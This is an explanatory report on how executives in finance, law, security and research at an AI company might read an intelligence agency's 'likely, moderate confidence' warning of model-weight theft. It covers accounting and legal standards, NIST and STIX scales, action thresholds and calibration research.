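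The experiment on displaced civilians partly tests whether the severity of an outcome affects the numbers readers assign to probability words. Participants gave much the same numbers whether the forecast was about half of the civilians surviving or half of them dying. Both versions described the same disaster, so the experiment tested only the effect of grimmer wording.

Which effect is stronger in a real warning probably depends on what the executive thinks of the sender. An executive used to tactful officials would adjust the probability upwards, while one who thinks security agencies exaggerate would lower it.

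### The direction of the phrase

"There is a small chance that the actor obtained the weights" and "It is unlikely that the actor obtained the weights" could describe the same probability, but the first makes the reader think about how the theft might have occurred, and the second about why it probably did not. Teigen calls such phrases directional because some, such as "it is possible", draw attention to the outcome happening, while others, such as "it is doubtful", draw attention to it not happening.

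Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would be effective as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Yet a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. People were more willing to endorse the treatment when the phrase drew attention to the chance that it would work rather than the chance that it wouldn't.

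*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that probability words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. Intelligence analysts are supposed to leave policy to others, but their readers may hear advice anyway. If analysts write that an actor "likely obtained a copy", an executive might take it as a hint to act, because the phrase draws attention to the possibility of theft. If they write that it is "not certain" that the actor obtained a copy, the same executive might take it as a hint to wait. Such hints may or may not change what companies do.

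A phrase's direction may sometimes also affect the number readers give it. The British scale uses "realistic possibility" for chances of about 40% to just under 50%, but the Dutch analysts and cadets gave it a median of 60%. They also greatly overestimated "remote chance". Both phrases are built on a noun that draws attention to the event happening, which may have raised the estimates. Dhami and colleagues did not test this explanation, and unfamiliarity with the English phrases could have had the same effect.

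Readers also agree less about phrases that suggest an event won't happen. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of best estimates was 21 percentage points for "unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely". In the re-analysis, 71% of best estimates for "likely" fell inside the official range, but only 55% for "unlikely". If this holds for executives, a board told that theft is "unlikely" will disagree more about the danger than one told that it is "likely".

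Anyone who passes on an agency's warning can reverse its direction. A manager who wanted to keep staff calm could change "likely obtained a copy" to "it is not certain that anyone obtained a copy". The new wording would be true, but according to Teigen, people have translated "not certain" into anything from 5 to 70%, so some of the staff would conclude that there was almost nothing to worry about.

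## What the same words already mean inside a company

The chief executive will probably pass the example warning to the heads of finance, law, security and research. They all use words such as "probable", "moderate" and "confidence" at work, but they learned their meanings from accounting rules, courts, risk manuals and statistics, not from ICD 203.

### Finance

US companies often have to report losses they are not yet sure of, such as the cost of an unfinished lawsuit. The accounting rule for these cases, ASC 450, grades a possible loss as probable, reasonably possible or remote. The grades come from a 1975 standard, reprinted in *AU Section 337B* by the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. A loss is "probable" if the events that would confirm it are "likely to occur", and "remote" if the chance is "slight". "Reasonably possible" covers everything in between. Deloitte's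 *History of Guidance on Contingencies* points out that the definitions contain no numbers.

ICD 203 puts "likely" and "probable" in the same band, but US accountants tend to reserve "probable" for chances of about 75% or more, although this is only a rule of thumb. A finance chief could therefore easily mistake the analysts' "likely" for the accountants' "probable". If a theft has a 60% chance, an analyst would call it "likely", but a US accountant using that rule would call it only "reasonably possible". This middle accounting grade also covers the directive's "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". Under the international standard, IAS 37, "probable" has a lower threshold of more likely than not, so it covers the directive's whole "likely" band.

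How likely a company judges a loss to be determines what investors see. Under the US rule, according to Deloitte's *Contingencies*, a company records a loss only if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts, and it can leave out a remote one. The textbook chapter *Accounting for Contingencies* says that many companies call all their uncertain losses "only reasonably possible" and so report no amounts. A finance chief who wanted to avoid reporting a loss might be tempted to classify a warning of weight theft the same way.

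Accountants also apply "probable" to the loss, while the analysts apply it to the theft. Suppose there is a 67% chance that the actor has the weights, and a 50% chance that such a theft would cost the company money, for example in damages to a business partner. The chance of a loss is then about 33%. The finance chief could accept the agency's judgment and still be right to tell the board that a loss is not probable.

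Even a proven theft might barely show in the accounts. US companies generally have to record research spending as an expense when they incur it, so weights that were very expensive to train may have little recorded value to write down. A lawsuit is a more plausible source of loss. But if no potential claimant has shown awareness of a claim, the company has to disclose it only if a claim is probable and an unfavourable outcome is at least reasonably possible. While only the company and the agency know of the suspicion, a claim may well not be probable.

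The date of the theft also matters, because a company can record a loss in a given year's accounts only if the loss had probably occurred by the end of that year, though it may learn of the loss later. If the agency dates a theft to "this autumn", a company whose financial year ends on 31 December would count it in that year, but one whose year ends on 30 September would have to ask the agency for a more exact date.

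### Law

Lawyers use a stricter "probable" than accountants do. When auditors ask about a lawsuit, a company's lawyers generally follow a policy the American Bar Association adopted in 1975. Under that policy, a defeat is "probable" only if the client's prospects of success are slight and it is extremely doubtful that the other side will fail. In ICD 203's terms, that is closer to "very likely" or "almost certain" than to "likely".

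The general counsel may be more inclined to compare the warning with the standards of proof that courts use. In most US civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely than not, a chance above 50%. Any chance in the "likely" band meets that standard, and so does 52%, which an analyst would call a "roughly even chance".

Courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some of the more serious claims, but they have not set a percentage for it. In *United States v. Fatico*, a 1978 case, Judge Jack Weinstein reported the percentages that fellow federal judges in New York gave for each standard of proof. Most put "clear and convincing" between 60 and 75%, within the directive's "likely" band. Because the 2018 cyber attribution guide uses the same phrase to define moderate confidence, a lawyer who knew the guide might well read the warning's second sentence as a probability.

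"Reasonable belief" has no numerical probability attached either. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, a lawyer "reasonably believes" something if the lawyer believes it and the circumstances make the belief reasonable. Such a belief can be false, so a warning from an intelligence agency could give an executive a reasonable belief in a theft that never happened. Proving a theft in court would be much harder, because the company has the agency's conclusion but not its evidence.

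Counsel may also ask whether the company now *knows* of a theft, because many legal duties begin with knowledge or discovery. Contracts may require the company to tell customers or insurers about any breach it discovers. A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gave public companies four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding it was material. They had to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

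In the model rules, "knows" means actual knowledge, which others may infer from the circumstances. By that definition, the company knows that an agency suspects a theft but not that one took place, since the analysts allow a 20 to 45% chance that the actor never got the weights.

That distinction may not protect the company for long. Some duties depend on what a company should have known, and US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court said a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. The court did not say whether 67% is a high probability. But a company that refused to search its logs for fear of what it might find would probably be in a worse legal position than one that searched and found nothing.

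### Security

Security teams often rate risks with the help of NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which comes from the US standards agency. The guide has five levels for the likelihood that an adversary will attack:

| NIST level | Score | NIST's description | ICD 203 terms for roughly the same numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | almost certain | almost certain |
| High | 80–95 | highly likely | very likely |
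| Moderate | 21–79 | somewhat likely | unlikely, roughly even chance, likely |
| Low | 5–20 | unlikely | very unlikely |
| Very low | 0–4 | highly unlikely | almost no chance |

"Moderate" is so broad that the security team's rating could stay the same even if the agency revised its judgment from "unlikely" to "likely". "Unlikely" also means something different in each system. A security engineer who heard the agency call a theft "unlikely" might assume a chance of at most 20%, although the analysts could mean as much as 45%.

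NIST explains in a footnote that these numbers are scores, not likelihoods in the strict sense. For example, if an attack has a "moderate" likelihood of starting and a "very high" likelihood of doing harm once it starts, NIST's table for combining the two rates the overall likelihood as "high". Probabilities cannot combine this way, because the chance that an attack starts and does harm cannot exceed the chance that it starts. If the two chances were 50% and 98%, the overall chance would be 49%.

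The FAIR Institute's *Examining a Defense of NIST 800-30* recommends combining numerical ranges instead, which avoids this error. It also criticizes NIST's ratings for having no time frame, so a "high" likelihood could refer to this week or to a whole lifetime. That criticism is fair for the table on deliberate attacks, but the table on accidents and natural disasters includes frequencies, such as one to ten times a year for "moderate".

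The guide uses the same five levels for an adversary's capability and intent and for the severity of a weakness, so "moderate" in a security report may not describe a probability. A separate scale rates a threat as "confirmed" if the organisation has seen it, "anticipated" if a trusted source has reported it, and "possible" if a somewhat credible source has described it. A team using this scale would label the theft in the example warning "anticipated", which sounds as if it has not happened yet.

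Threat-intelligence analysts, who track hackers on behalf of companies, use language closer to the government's. Lee reports in *Structuring Cyber Threat Intelligence Assessments* that most organisations use Kent's probability words, or similar ones, together with low, moderate and high confidence. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* follows ICD 203 directly. But one of Lee's own examples, "We assess with low confidence" that "our company is a target", gives a confidence level and no probability. The summary of a 2023 hack.lu talk, *Why does the CTI industry struggle with communicating uncertainties?*, says that even reputable vendors can struggle to express uncertainty consistently within a single report.

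Software can merge confidence levels and probability words into a single number. Many security products exchange data in a format called STIX, which has a field for confidence. Kelley, an analyst who helped design the field, described it as a whole number from 0 to 100 for the producer's confidence that the data are correct. The designers planned official conversions to that number from both the low, medium and high scale and probability words. According to EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, one company's product exports "medium" as 50.

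Under ICD 203, analysts put confidence and likelihood in separate sentences, but STIX has only one field for both. If someone entered the example warning's "moderate confidence" there as "medium", another company could receive a report of weight theft marked "50" and read it as a 50% chance. Someone who entered "likely" would use a different conversion. The US government also uses this field. CISA's *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* covers confidence scores in the agency's automated feed of threat data, so a security team may already be used to seeing government "confidence" as a number.

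The concepts behind ICD 203 do seem to work outside government. CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020) reports that experts at an ODNI-sponsored conference agreed that these concepts apply in business. The experts also warned that readers may be less sophisticated than the analysis they receive, and suggested educating them.

### Data science

An AI company's researchers will probably associate "confidence" with the confidence interval. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Its measured accuracy is 80%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. The "95%" means that if researchers drew many new sets of 1,000 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

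A judgment about a suspected theft isn't based on such a sample, so a researcher would be wrong to read the "55–80%" range for "likely" as a confidence interval.

With the same data, a statistician can be more confident only by accepting a wider interval. The 99% interval for the same test runs from about 76.7 to 83.3%. Intelligence analysts normally move from moderate to high confidence because their evidence has improved, so a reader should consider a narrower range of probabilities. A research head who applied the statistical rule would mistakenly consider a wider range.

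In machine learning, "confidence" often means the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. If an image classifier labels a picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.6, the score is meant to be a 60% chance that the picture shows a cat. Staff who work with such scores every day could well read "moderate confidence" as a probability of about 0.5 or 0.6.

"Likelihood" can also be misread, because to a statistician it means the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true. In the earlier example of a suspicious night-time transfer, the chance of seeing the transfer if there was a theft was 80%, but the chance of theft after seeing the transfer was 68%.

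### How AI developers use "high confidence"

AI developers also make such judgments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The report calls the hackers "a Chinese state-sponsored group" without qualification, but in a blog post with the same title, Anthropic wrote that it assessed this "with high confidence". Neither document defines the phrase or explains how the company identified the group.

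Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and a choice of targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Their work schedule is circumstantial evidence, and Klein said there was other evidence that he could not reveal.

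Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found some of the behaviour odd for Chinese spies, who could have used a private model but chose an American company that was likely to catch them. Saade suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. That would explain the behaviour and still leave Chinese spies as the culprits, but a full intelligence assessment should discuss this sort of puzzle.

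Most critics instead wanted indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report had none. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said it also lacked any "attribution hint", and the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* made a similar point about missing details. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often humans had stepped in and where the model had failed.

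Outsiders could not check Anthropic's "high confidence", though none of this shows that it blamed the wrong group. An AI company that received the example warning would be in the same position as those outsiders. Anthropic's confidence level applied only to the culprit's identity. The post first said that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, and a day after publication Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

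Anthropic gave more of its reasoning in its next accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, each with high confidence. It said it had traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched request metadata with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the firm's product plans. It also said other companies had confirmed the findings "in some cases", but did not say which.

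Readers could therefore see what kind of evidence supported each claim but could not inspect the evidence itself. High confidence about who was responsible also did not settle whether the practice was unlawful. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* cites the South China Morning Post, which called the matter an "AI training grey area".

By September 2026, Anthropic was publishing indicators of compromise for some cases and using a wider range of terms. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes distillation campaigns to Chinese labs with high confidence, calls one user "likely" affiliated with the Chinese military, and says that a Chinese technology company was "almost certainly" unaware that DeepSeek was passing its data to Claude. It also describes the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 as a "suspected"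 state-sponsored campaign, although the company's blog post at the time expressed high confidence in the state link. The change may just be loose wording, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic had become less sure.

### Four readings of the example warning

The readings below are illustrative and do not come from research. They assume that the analysts' estimate is 67% and that each reader interprets the wording out of professional habit.

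The finance chief compares 67% with the usual 75% threshold and decides the theft is not "probable". Any resulting loss is even less probable, and nobody can estimate its size. "Moderate confidence" has no meaning in the accounting rule, so the finance chief ignores it and tells the chief executive that the company may need a note in its accounts, but nothing more.

The general counsel notices that the theft is more likely than not. In the general counsel's view, the company does not yet know of a theft, but it does know of the warning, and a court might later ask what it did next. The general counsel advises the company to search its logs and keep a record of the search.

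The security chief enters the theft in the company's risk register as "moderate", which on NIST's scale could be anything from 21 to 79. A colleague copies "moderate confidence" into the threat database, where it becomes 50. The security chief starts looking for the intruder but gives the case the same priority as the other moderate risks.

The research head looks up "likely", mistakes its range of 55 to 80% for a confidence interval, and asks how many observations the agency used. When nobody can answer, the research head turns to "moderate confidence", reads it as a score of about 0.5, and concludes that the agency is guessing.

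Only the research head has rejected the agency's estimate, but if all four reported back at the same meeting, the chief executive might think that the lawyer believed the agency and the other three doubted it.

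## When a warning should move a company to act

Even if the heads of finance, law, security and research all agreed that "likely" means about a 67% chance of theft, they couldn't decide what to do from the warning alone. The decision also depends on how much harm a theft would do and how much of that harm the company could still prevent.

### The action threshold

A protective measure has a cost, C, which the company pays whether or not anyone took the weights. A theft would cause a loss, L, and the measure would prevent a share of that loss, e. If the probability of theft is p, the measure saves p × e × L on average, so it is worth taking if

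p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the action threshold, C ÷ (e × L), which is the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost.

Suppose a theft would cost the company $500 million, and taking its model-weight servers offline to rebuild their defences would cost $20 million. (These figures and the company's other figures below are invented.) If the thief already has a complete copy, rebuilding can't get it back, but it might still stop the thief from taking software and notes that make the model easier to run. If that prevents 10% of the loss, or $50 million, the threshold for acting is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

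If the thief is still copying the file, going offline could leave them with an incomplete and perhaps useless set of weights. If going offline prevents 60% of the loss, or $300 million, the threshold falls to 20 ÷ 300, or about 7%.

| | Theft complete | Copying under way |
|---|---|---|
| Saving if the theft is real | $50 million | $300 million |
| Action threshold | 40% | about 7% |
| Average net gain at a 67% chance | $13.5 million | $181 million |
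| Average net gain at a 30% chance | –$5 million | $70 million |
| Average net gain at a 15% chance | –$12.5 million | $25 million |

The tense of a warning can therefore matter more than its probability word. On the ICD 203 scale, a 30% chance that someone has stolen the weights and a 30% chance that someone is stealing them are both "unlikely", but only the second justifies spending the $20 million. A 15% chance that copying is in progress justifies the measure by a wider margin than a 67% chance that the theft is finished, although an executive who looked only at the probability words would worry more about "likely obtained" than about "is very unlikely to be copying".

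The past tense "obtained" in the example warning suggests a finished theft but leaves open whether the intruder has left. An intruder still in the network could also take the company's next model, and the company should count that as a separate possible loss. If there were a 15% chance of a second theft, and rebuilding would save $300 million in that case, that risk alone would justify spending the $20 million. So the executive should ask when the agency last saw any activity.

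The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A state that used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power grids would harm people who have no connection to the company. If the harm to everyone totaled $5 billion and the measure still prevented 10% of it, the threshold for a completed theft would be 4% instead of 40%. An official responsible for the public could therefore reasonably expect the company to act at a probability too low to justify the measure by the company's losses alone.

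A low threshold means many false alarms. A company that acted 15 times at a probability of one in 15 would spend $300 million, save $300 million once and waste its effort the other 14 times. By then its staff might have stopped taking alarms seriously. Meteorologists use a simpler version of the same formula to value forecasts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) modifies that version so that fewer people comply as false alarms become more common, which changes the best probability at which to issue a warning. A company that expects its staff to react the same way has good reason to reserve its most disruptive measures for somewhat higher probabilities than the basic formula suggests.

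### Why cheap measures should come first

Since the threshold is proportional to cost, a cheap measure can be worth taking even if it prevents only a small part of the loss. The table assumes a completed theft.

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace passwords and access keys | $0.5 million | $10 million | 5% |
| Move the remaining secrets to isolated servers | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
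| Go offline and rebuild | $20 million | $50 million | 40% |
| Rush out the next model, so that the stolen one loses value sooner | $120 million | $150 million | 80% |

The first three measures are worth taking anywhere in the "likely" band, but the last only once the probability reaches the top of that band. The company can therefore act before deciding whether it believes the warning. For example, it can replace the passwords at a probability too low to justify rushing out a new model.

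The savings in the table can overlap, so the company should judge each measure by what it adds to those already in place. If new passwords had already prevented $10 million of the loss that rebuilding would otherwise prevent, rebuilding would save only $40 million, and its threshold would rise to 50%.

Searching the logs can be valuable if it changes a later decision, even though it prevents no loss by itself. Suppose the chance of theft is 35%, just too low to justify rebuilding, and a search would detect half of all thefts and never raise a false alarm. The search has a 17.5% chance of finding a theft, which would lead the company to rebuild for a net gain of $30 million, so it is worth $5.25 million on average. If the chance of theft is only 5%, the search is still worth $750,000. A search that cost $100,000 would pay for itself at any probability of theft above about 0.7%, which is below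 the lowest band in ICD 203.

Real searches raise false alarms, which would lower these values. But the first step, keeping the logs, costs very little, and the company may not be able to do it later because many systems routinely delete old records.

### What confidence adds

None of these calculations uses the warning's second sentence, "We have moderate confidence in this judgment." The official definitions of confidence mostly concern the quality of the sources, and it isn't obvious how that should affect the decision. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single confidence level combines three things that can vary separately:

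- Reliability of the available evidence: how far the estimate depends on facts about this case, as opposed to what the analysts assumed beforehand.
- Range of reasonable opinion: how widely sensible people could differ about the right estimate.
- Responsiveness to new information: how much the estimate might change with further work, given the time and resources available.

A doctor can call a disease "very unlikely" only because few people have it, or because many tests found no sign of it in the patient. The probability may be the same, but the evidence in the second case is much more reliable. Climate scientists may have reliable evidence and still disagree widely because their models differ. An estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is largely speculation, but a few more months of study would probably not change it much.

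Warnings that give a 67% chance of weight theft could differ in the same ways. The analysts might have a source who saw the file, or only the thief's record of stealing from similar companies. The 67% might be every analyst's estimate or an average of 40% and 94%. The analysts might expect to learn nothing more, or they might be waiting for the company to check one log.

Only responsiveness bears directly on whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, illustrate this with three imaginary reports on the search for Osama bin Laden. Each gives a current estimate of 70% and describes what the estimate might be a month later. The table applies their figures to the company's decision about rebuilding after a completed theft, using the 40% threshold for that decision.

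| Further information | Possible estimates a month later | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None expected | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally probable | nothing |
| Probably minor | 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0% (5%) | $1 million |
| Possibly decisive | 100% (a 35% chance), 70% (50%) or 0% (15%) | $3 million |

Waiting helps only if the estimate could fall below 40%, because only then would the company change its mind and save the $20 million. The chance of that is 5% in the second row, for an average saving of $1 million, and 15% in the third, for an average saving of $3 million.

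These values assume that delay costs nothing. If the thief is still copying the file and will finish within the month, waiting cuts the saving from $300 million to $50 million. At a 70% chance of theft, waiting costs the company an average of $175 million, far more than the information is worth.

The possible future estimates in each row average 70%, as they must. Analysts who expect their estimate to rise next month should raise it now. If an official tells the company, "We're at 'likely', but we expect to be at 'very likely' soon", the executive should ask why the agency hasn't already raised its estimate.

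### The Syrian reactor

Two presidential decisions show how much confidence can matter when leaders consider using force. In 2007 US intelligence officials told President George W. Bush that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. They had dozens of photographs from the site, some taken inside the building, and matched them to satellite images.

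*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) records how confident the officials were in their conclusions. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters. They had medium confidence, at the time, that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, and low confidence that it was for a weapons programme. They still believed it was for weapons, because the site had no power lines and they could think of no other reason for Syria to take such trouble. Their confidence was low because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel, or any work on a bomb. When reporters pressed them on the low rating, one official insisted that it was "not more or less sure" and only described how much evidence there was.

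Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, later recalled telling Bush that the reactor was "of course" part of a weapons programme, but that he could give that judgment only with low confidence. According to Hayden, Bush answered that his policy on pre-emptive attacks required an imminent threat, which a low-confidence judgment made very hard to justify, and said, "We will not strike the facility."

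Probability alone doesn't explain this, since the analysts were nearly certain. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* offers two explanations: the evidence about weapons was too unreliable to justify an attack to others, and there was time to gather more because analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material.

The second explanation needs a qualification. Officials at the 2008 briefing said the reactor had been only weeks, or possibly months, from starting up. Both statements could be true, since a reactor has to run before anyone can extract plutonium from its fuel. But waiting carried little risk only for someone worried about the bomb and not about the reactor starting. Israel, which regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, bombed the site on 6 September 2007.

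The two governments differed over how much they stood to lose. They had exchanged intelligence on the site, so their estimates of the probability were probably similar. Two AI companies could likewise read the same warning correctly and make different choices, for example if one had a single valuable model and the other was about to replace the model at risk.

### The search for bin Laden

In autumn 2010 intelligence officials told President Barack Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked them to find out more. By the following spring they had tried every practical method without identifying the people inside, and the longer Obama waited, the more likely those people were to notice the surveillance and leave. Obama then ordered the raid. According to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, the only major element of uncertainty that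 had changed since the autumn was responsiveness, meaning how much new information could be expected to change the estimate.

Obama's advisers never agreed on the probability that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put it at 95%, and the agency's Michael Morell put it at 60%. Most others said about 80%, but some said 40% or even 30%. Morell said that everyone had the same intelligence and that the differences came from past experience. He had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, which made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

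Friedman and Zeckhauser think this was too low. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95% is 69%, and the lowest figure came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence. In an NPR interview (WUSF, 2014), Friedman said Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* treats Obama's "50/50" as a probability, but *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this, citing his later complaint about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Obama may well have meant only that nobody knew, as many survey participants seem to when they answer "50%". The difference would have affected the decision only if the threshold for the raid was between 50% and 69%.

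A company's chief executive could hear from one adviser that the chance of theft is 40% and from another that it is 95%. Averaging the two is a reasonable start if the advisers have seen the same evidence, but it can be badly wrong if each has seen something different. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both begin with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knew both facts would presumably go higher than either. An agency with a report from abroad and a company with an odd entry in its logs may be in the same position as the two analysts.

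### Two experiments on the three kinds of confidence

The two presidential cases come largely from memoirs and journalists' accounts, and participants may have remembered their reasoning as tidier than it was. Behavioural research also suggests that people struggle with abstract kinds of uncertainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* therefore reports two experiments that test whether their distinctions matter in practice.

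The first experiment involved 223 officials, mostly military officers, studying at the US National War College in 2016. They read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a reported terrorist plot. Each scenario gave a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. It also described the evidence as plentiful or scarce, the analysts' disagreement as minimal or significant, and their estimate as likely or unlikely to change with further investigation. The researchers varied all four elements at random. The officials then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether leaders should act, whether they should gather more information first, and whether acting would be unethical or hard to defend in public.

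A higher probability, less disagreement and an estimate that was unlikely to change each increased support for acting. More reliable evidence also seemed to increase it, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). As the researchers had predicted, how likely the estimate was to change (its responsiveness) affected the officials' willingness to delay at least twice as much as it affected any of their other ratings.

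Disagreement among the analysts also made officials more willing to delay, which the researchers had not predicted. The table shows average support for gathering more information.

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among analysts made no clear difference when the estimate could change, but it made officials reluctant to act even when the estimate was unlikely to change. The researchers call this reluctance sensible. But if further work won't settle the disagreement, waiting achieves nothing except perhaps political cover. A board might likewise commission another review because its advisers are split, even though everyone expects them to stay split afterward.

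In the second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online estimated the chances of political events, such as Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 election. For each estimate, they rated on five-point scales how much reliable information they had, how far reasonable people could differ, and how much more study might change their answer. The three ratings were identical only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases they differed by at least three points.

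The differences also followed a pattern. On the Clinton question, for example, participants tended to say that the evidence was unusually good and that further study wouldn't change their estimate much, but that there was unusual room for disagreement. They seem to have understood the distinctions without any training.

These results are more encouraging than Irwin and Mandel's finding that people confuse confidence with probability. This may be because Irwin and Mandel tested confidence terms, whereas Friedman and Zeckhauser described each kind of doubt in a plain sentence. Neither experiment involved company executives or real consequences, and the researchers warn that the effects may be larger or smaller in real decisions. We are inferring that an AI company's leaders would respond in the same way.

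### The objection that doubt about the odds should not matter

Many decision theorists would say that the officials should have ignored the reliability of the evidence unless they could wait for more evidence. Suppose a player wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. If the player can't tell the urns apart, the chance of winning is the average, 60%. A single urn known to contain 60% red marbles offers the same chance, so the player should value the two gambles equally.

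In practice, people prefer known odds. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that most people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. To justify this, they would have to believe that red and black each have less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%.

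By this argument, an executive who has to act today should do the same thing whether the agency says "67%, with high confidence" or "67%, with low confidence". The analysts should have allowed for weak evidence when they chose the number, so the executive should not lower it because their confidence is low.

Friedman and Zeckhauser say that caution should change the value placed on outcomes, not their probabilities. Caution can push a probability up or down, since people lower the odds of a success they are counting on and raise the odds of a disaster they fear. If a theft could bankrupt the company, a cautious executive should leave the agency's estimate alone and give more weight to the loss, which lowers the probability at which the company should act.

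One good reply to the objection is that confidence can matter when there is time to learn more, as the decision theorists themselves accept, and a company usually has some time. Another is ethical. Courts don't convict people because of their neighbourhood or their friends, even if those facts make guilt probable, and a company's choices can raise the same issue. Moving the weights to safer servers at a 67% probability mainly costs the company money. But dismissing an employee because there is a 67% chance that she helped the thief could ruin an innocent person, so the company should want solid evidence about her in particular.

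The company may also have to defend its decision. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that decision-makers need to know how firm the science behind a choice is, because opponents may attack weaknesses that the decision-makers did not suspect. A chief executive who took a popular model offline would face angry customers and directors, and would find the decision harder to defend with one unconfirmed report than with three sources that agreed. In the War College experiment, unreliable evidence most affected whether officials thought an action would be hard to defend in public.

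The case for acting without high confidence is strongest when the measures are quiet, reversible and a burden on the company itself. Moderate confidence is not a good reason for an executive to delay replacing passwords. Reliable evidence matters more when the company is about to accuse someone.

### Whether to take the stated chance at face value

A company can use the threshold to decide when to act only if the probability is accurate. If the analysts' "likely" judgments come true 40% of the time, the company should use 40%, not 67%. The two largest studies of such judgments found errors in opposite directions.

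In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 estimates between 2015 and 2023. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. The figure was 55% for statements they gave an 80% chance and 32% for those they gave a 10% chance. Some officials used words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

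On a standard measure of accuracy, 68% of the officials did worse than if they had answered "50%" to everything. The statements they thought more probable were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

The officials Friedman surveyed also tended to overrate whatever possibility they were asked about. He asked some for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100%, but across 280 such questions the total averaged 110%. The example warning could have the same problem because it mentions only one possibility. An executive could ask the agency to list the other explanations with a probability for each, then check whether all the probabilities add up to 100%.

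Friedman advises officials to treat outcomes that seem likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and to apply the same correction to other people's advice. But participants answered 30 to 40 survey questions each, quickly and without doing research or consulting colleagues. The results therefore measure intuition, whereas an agency normally reviews a judgment before sending it to anyone. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence made less extreme and more accurate estimates.

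In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 reviewed forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts but removed these numbers from the finished reports. The probabilities were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases.

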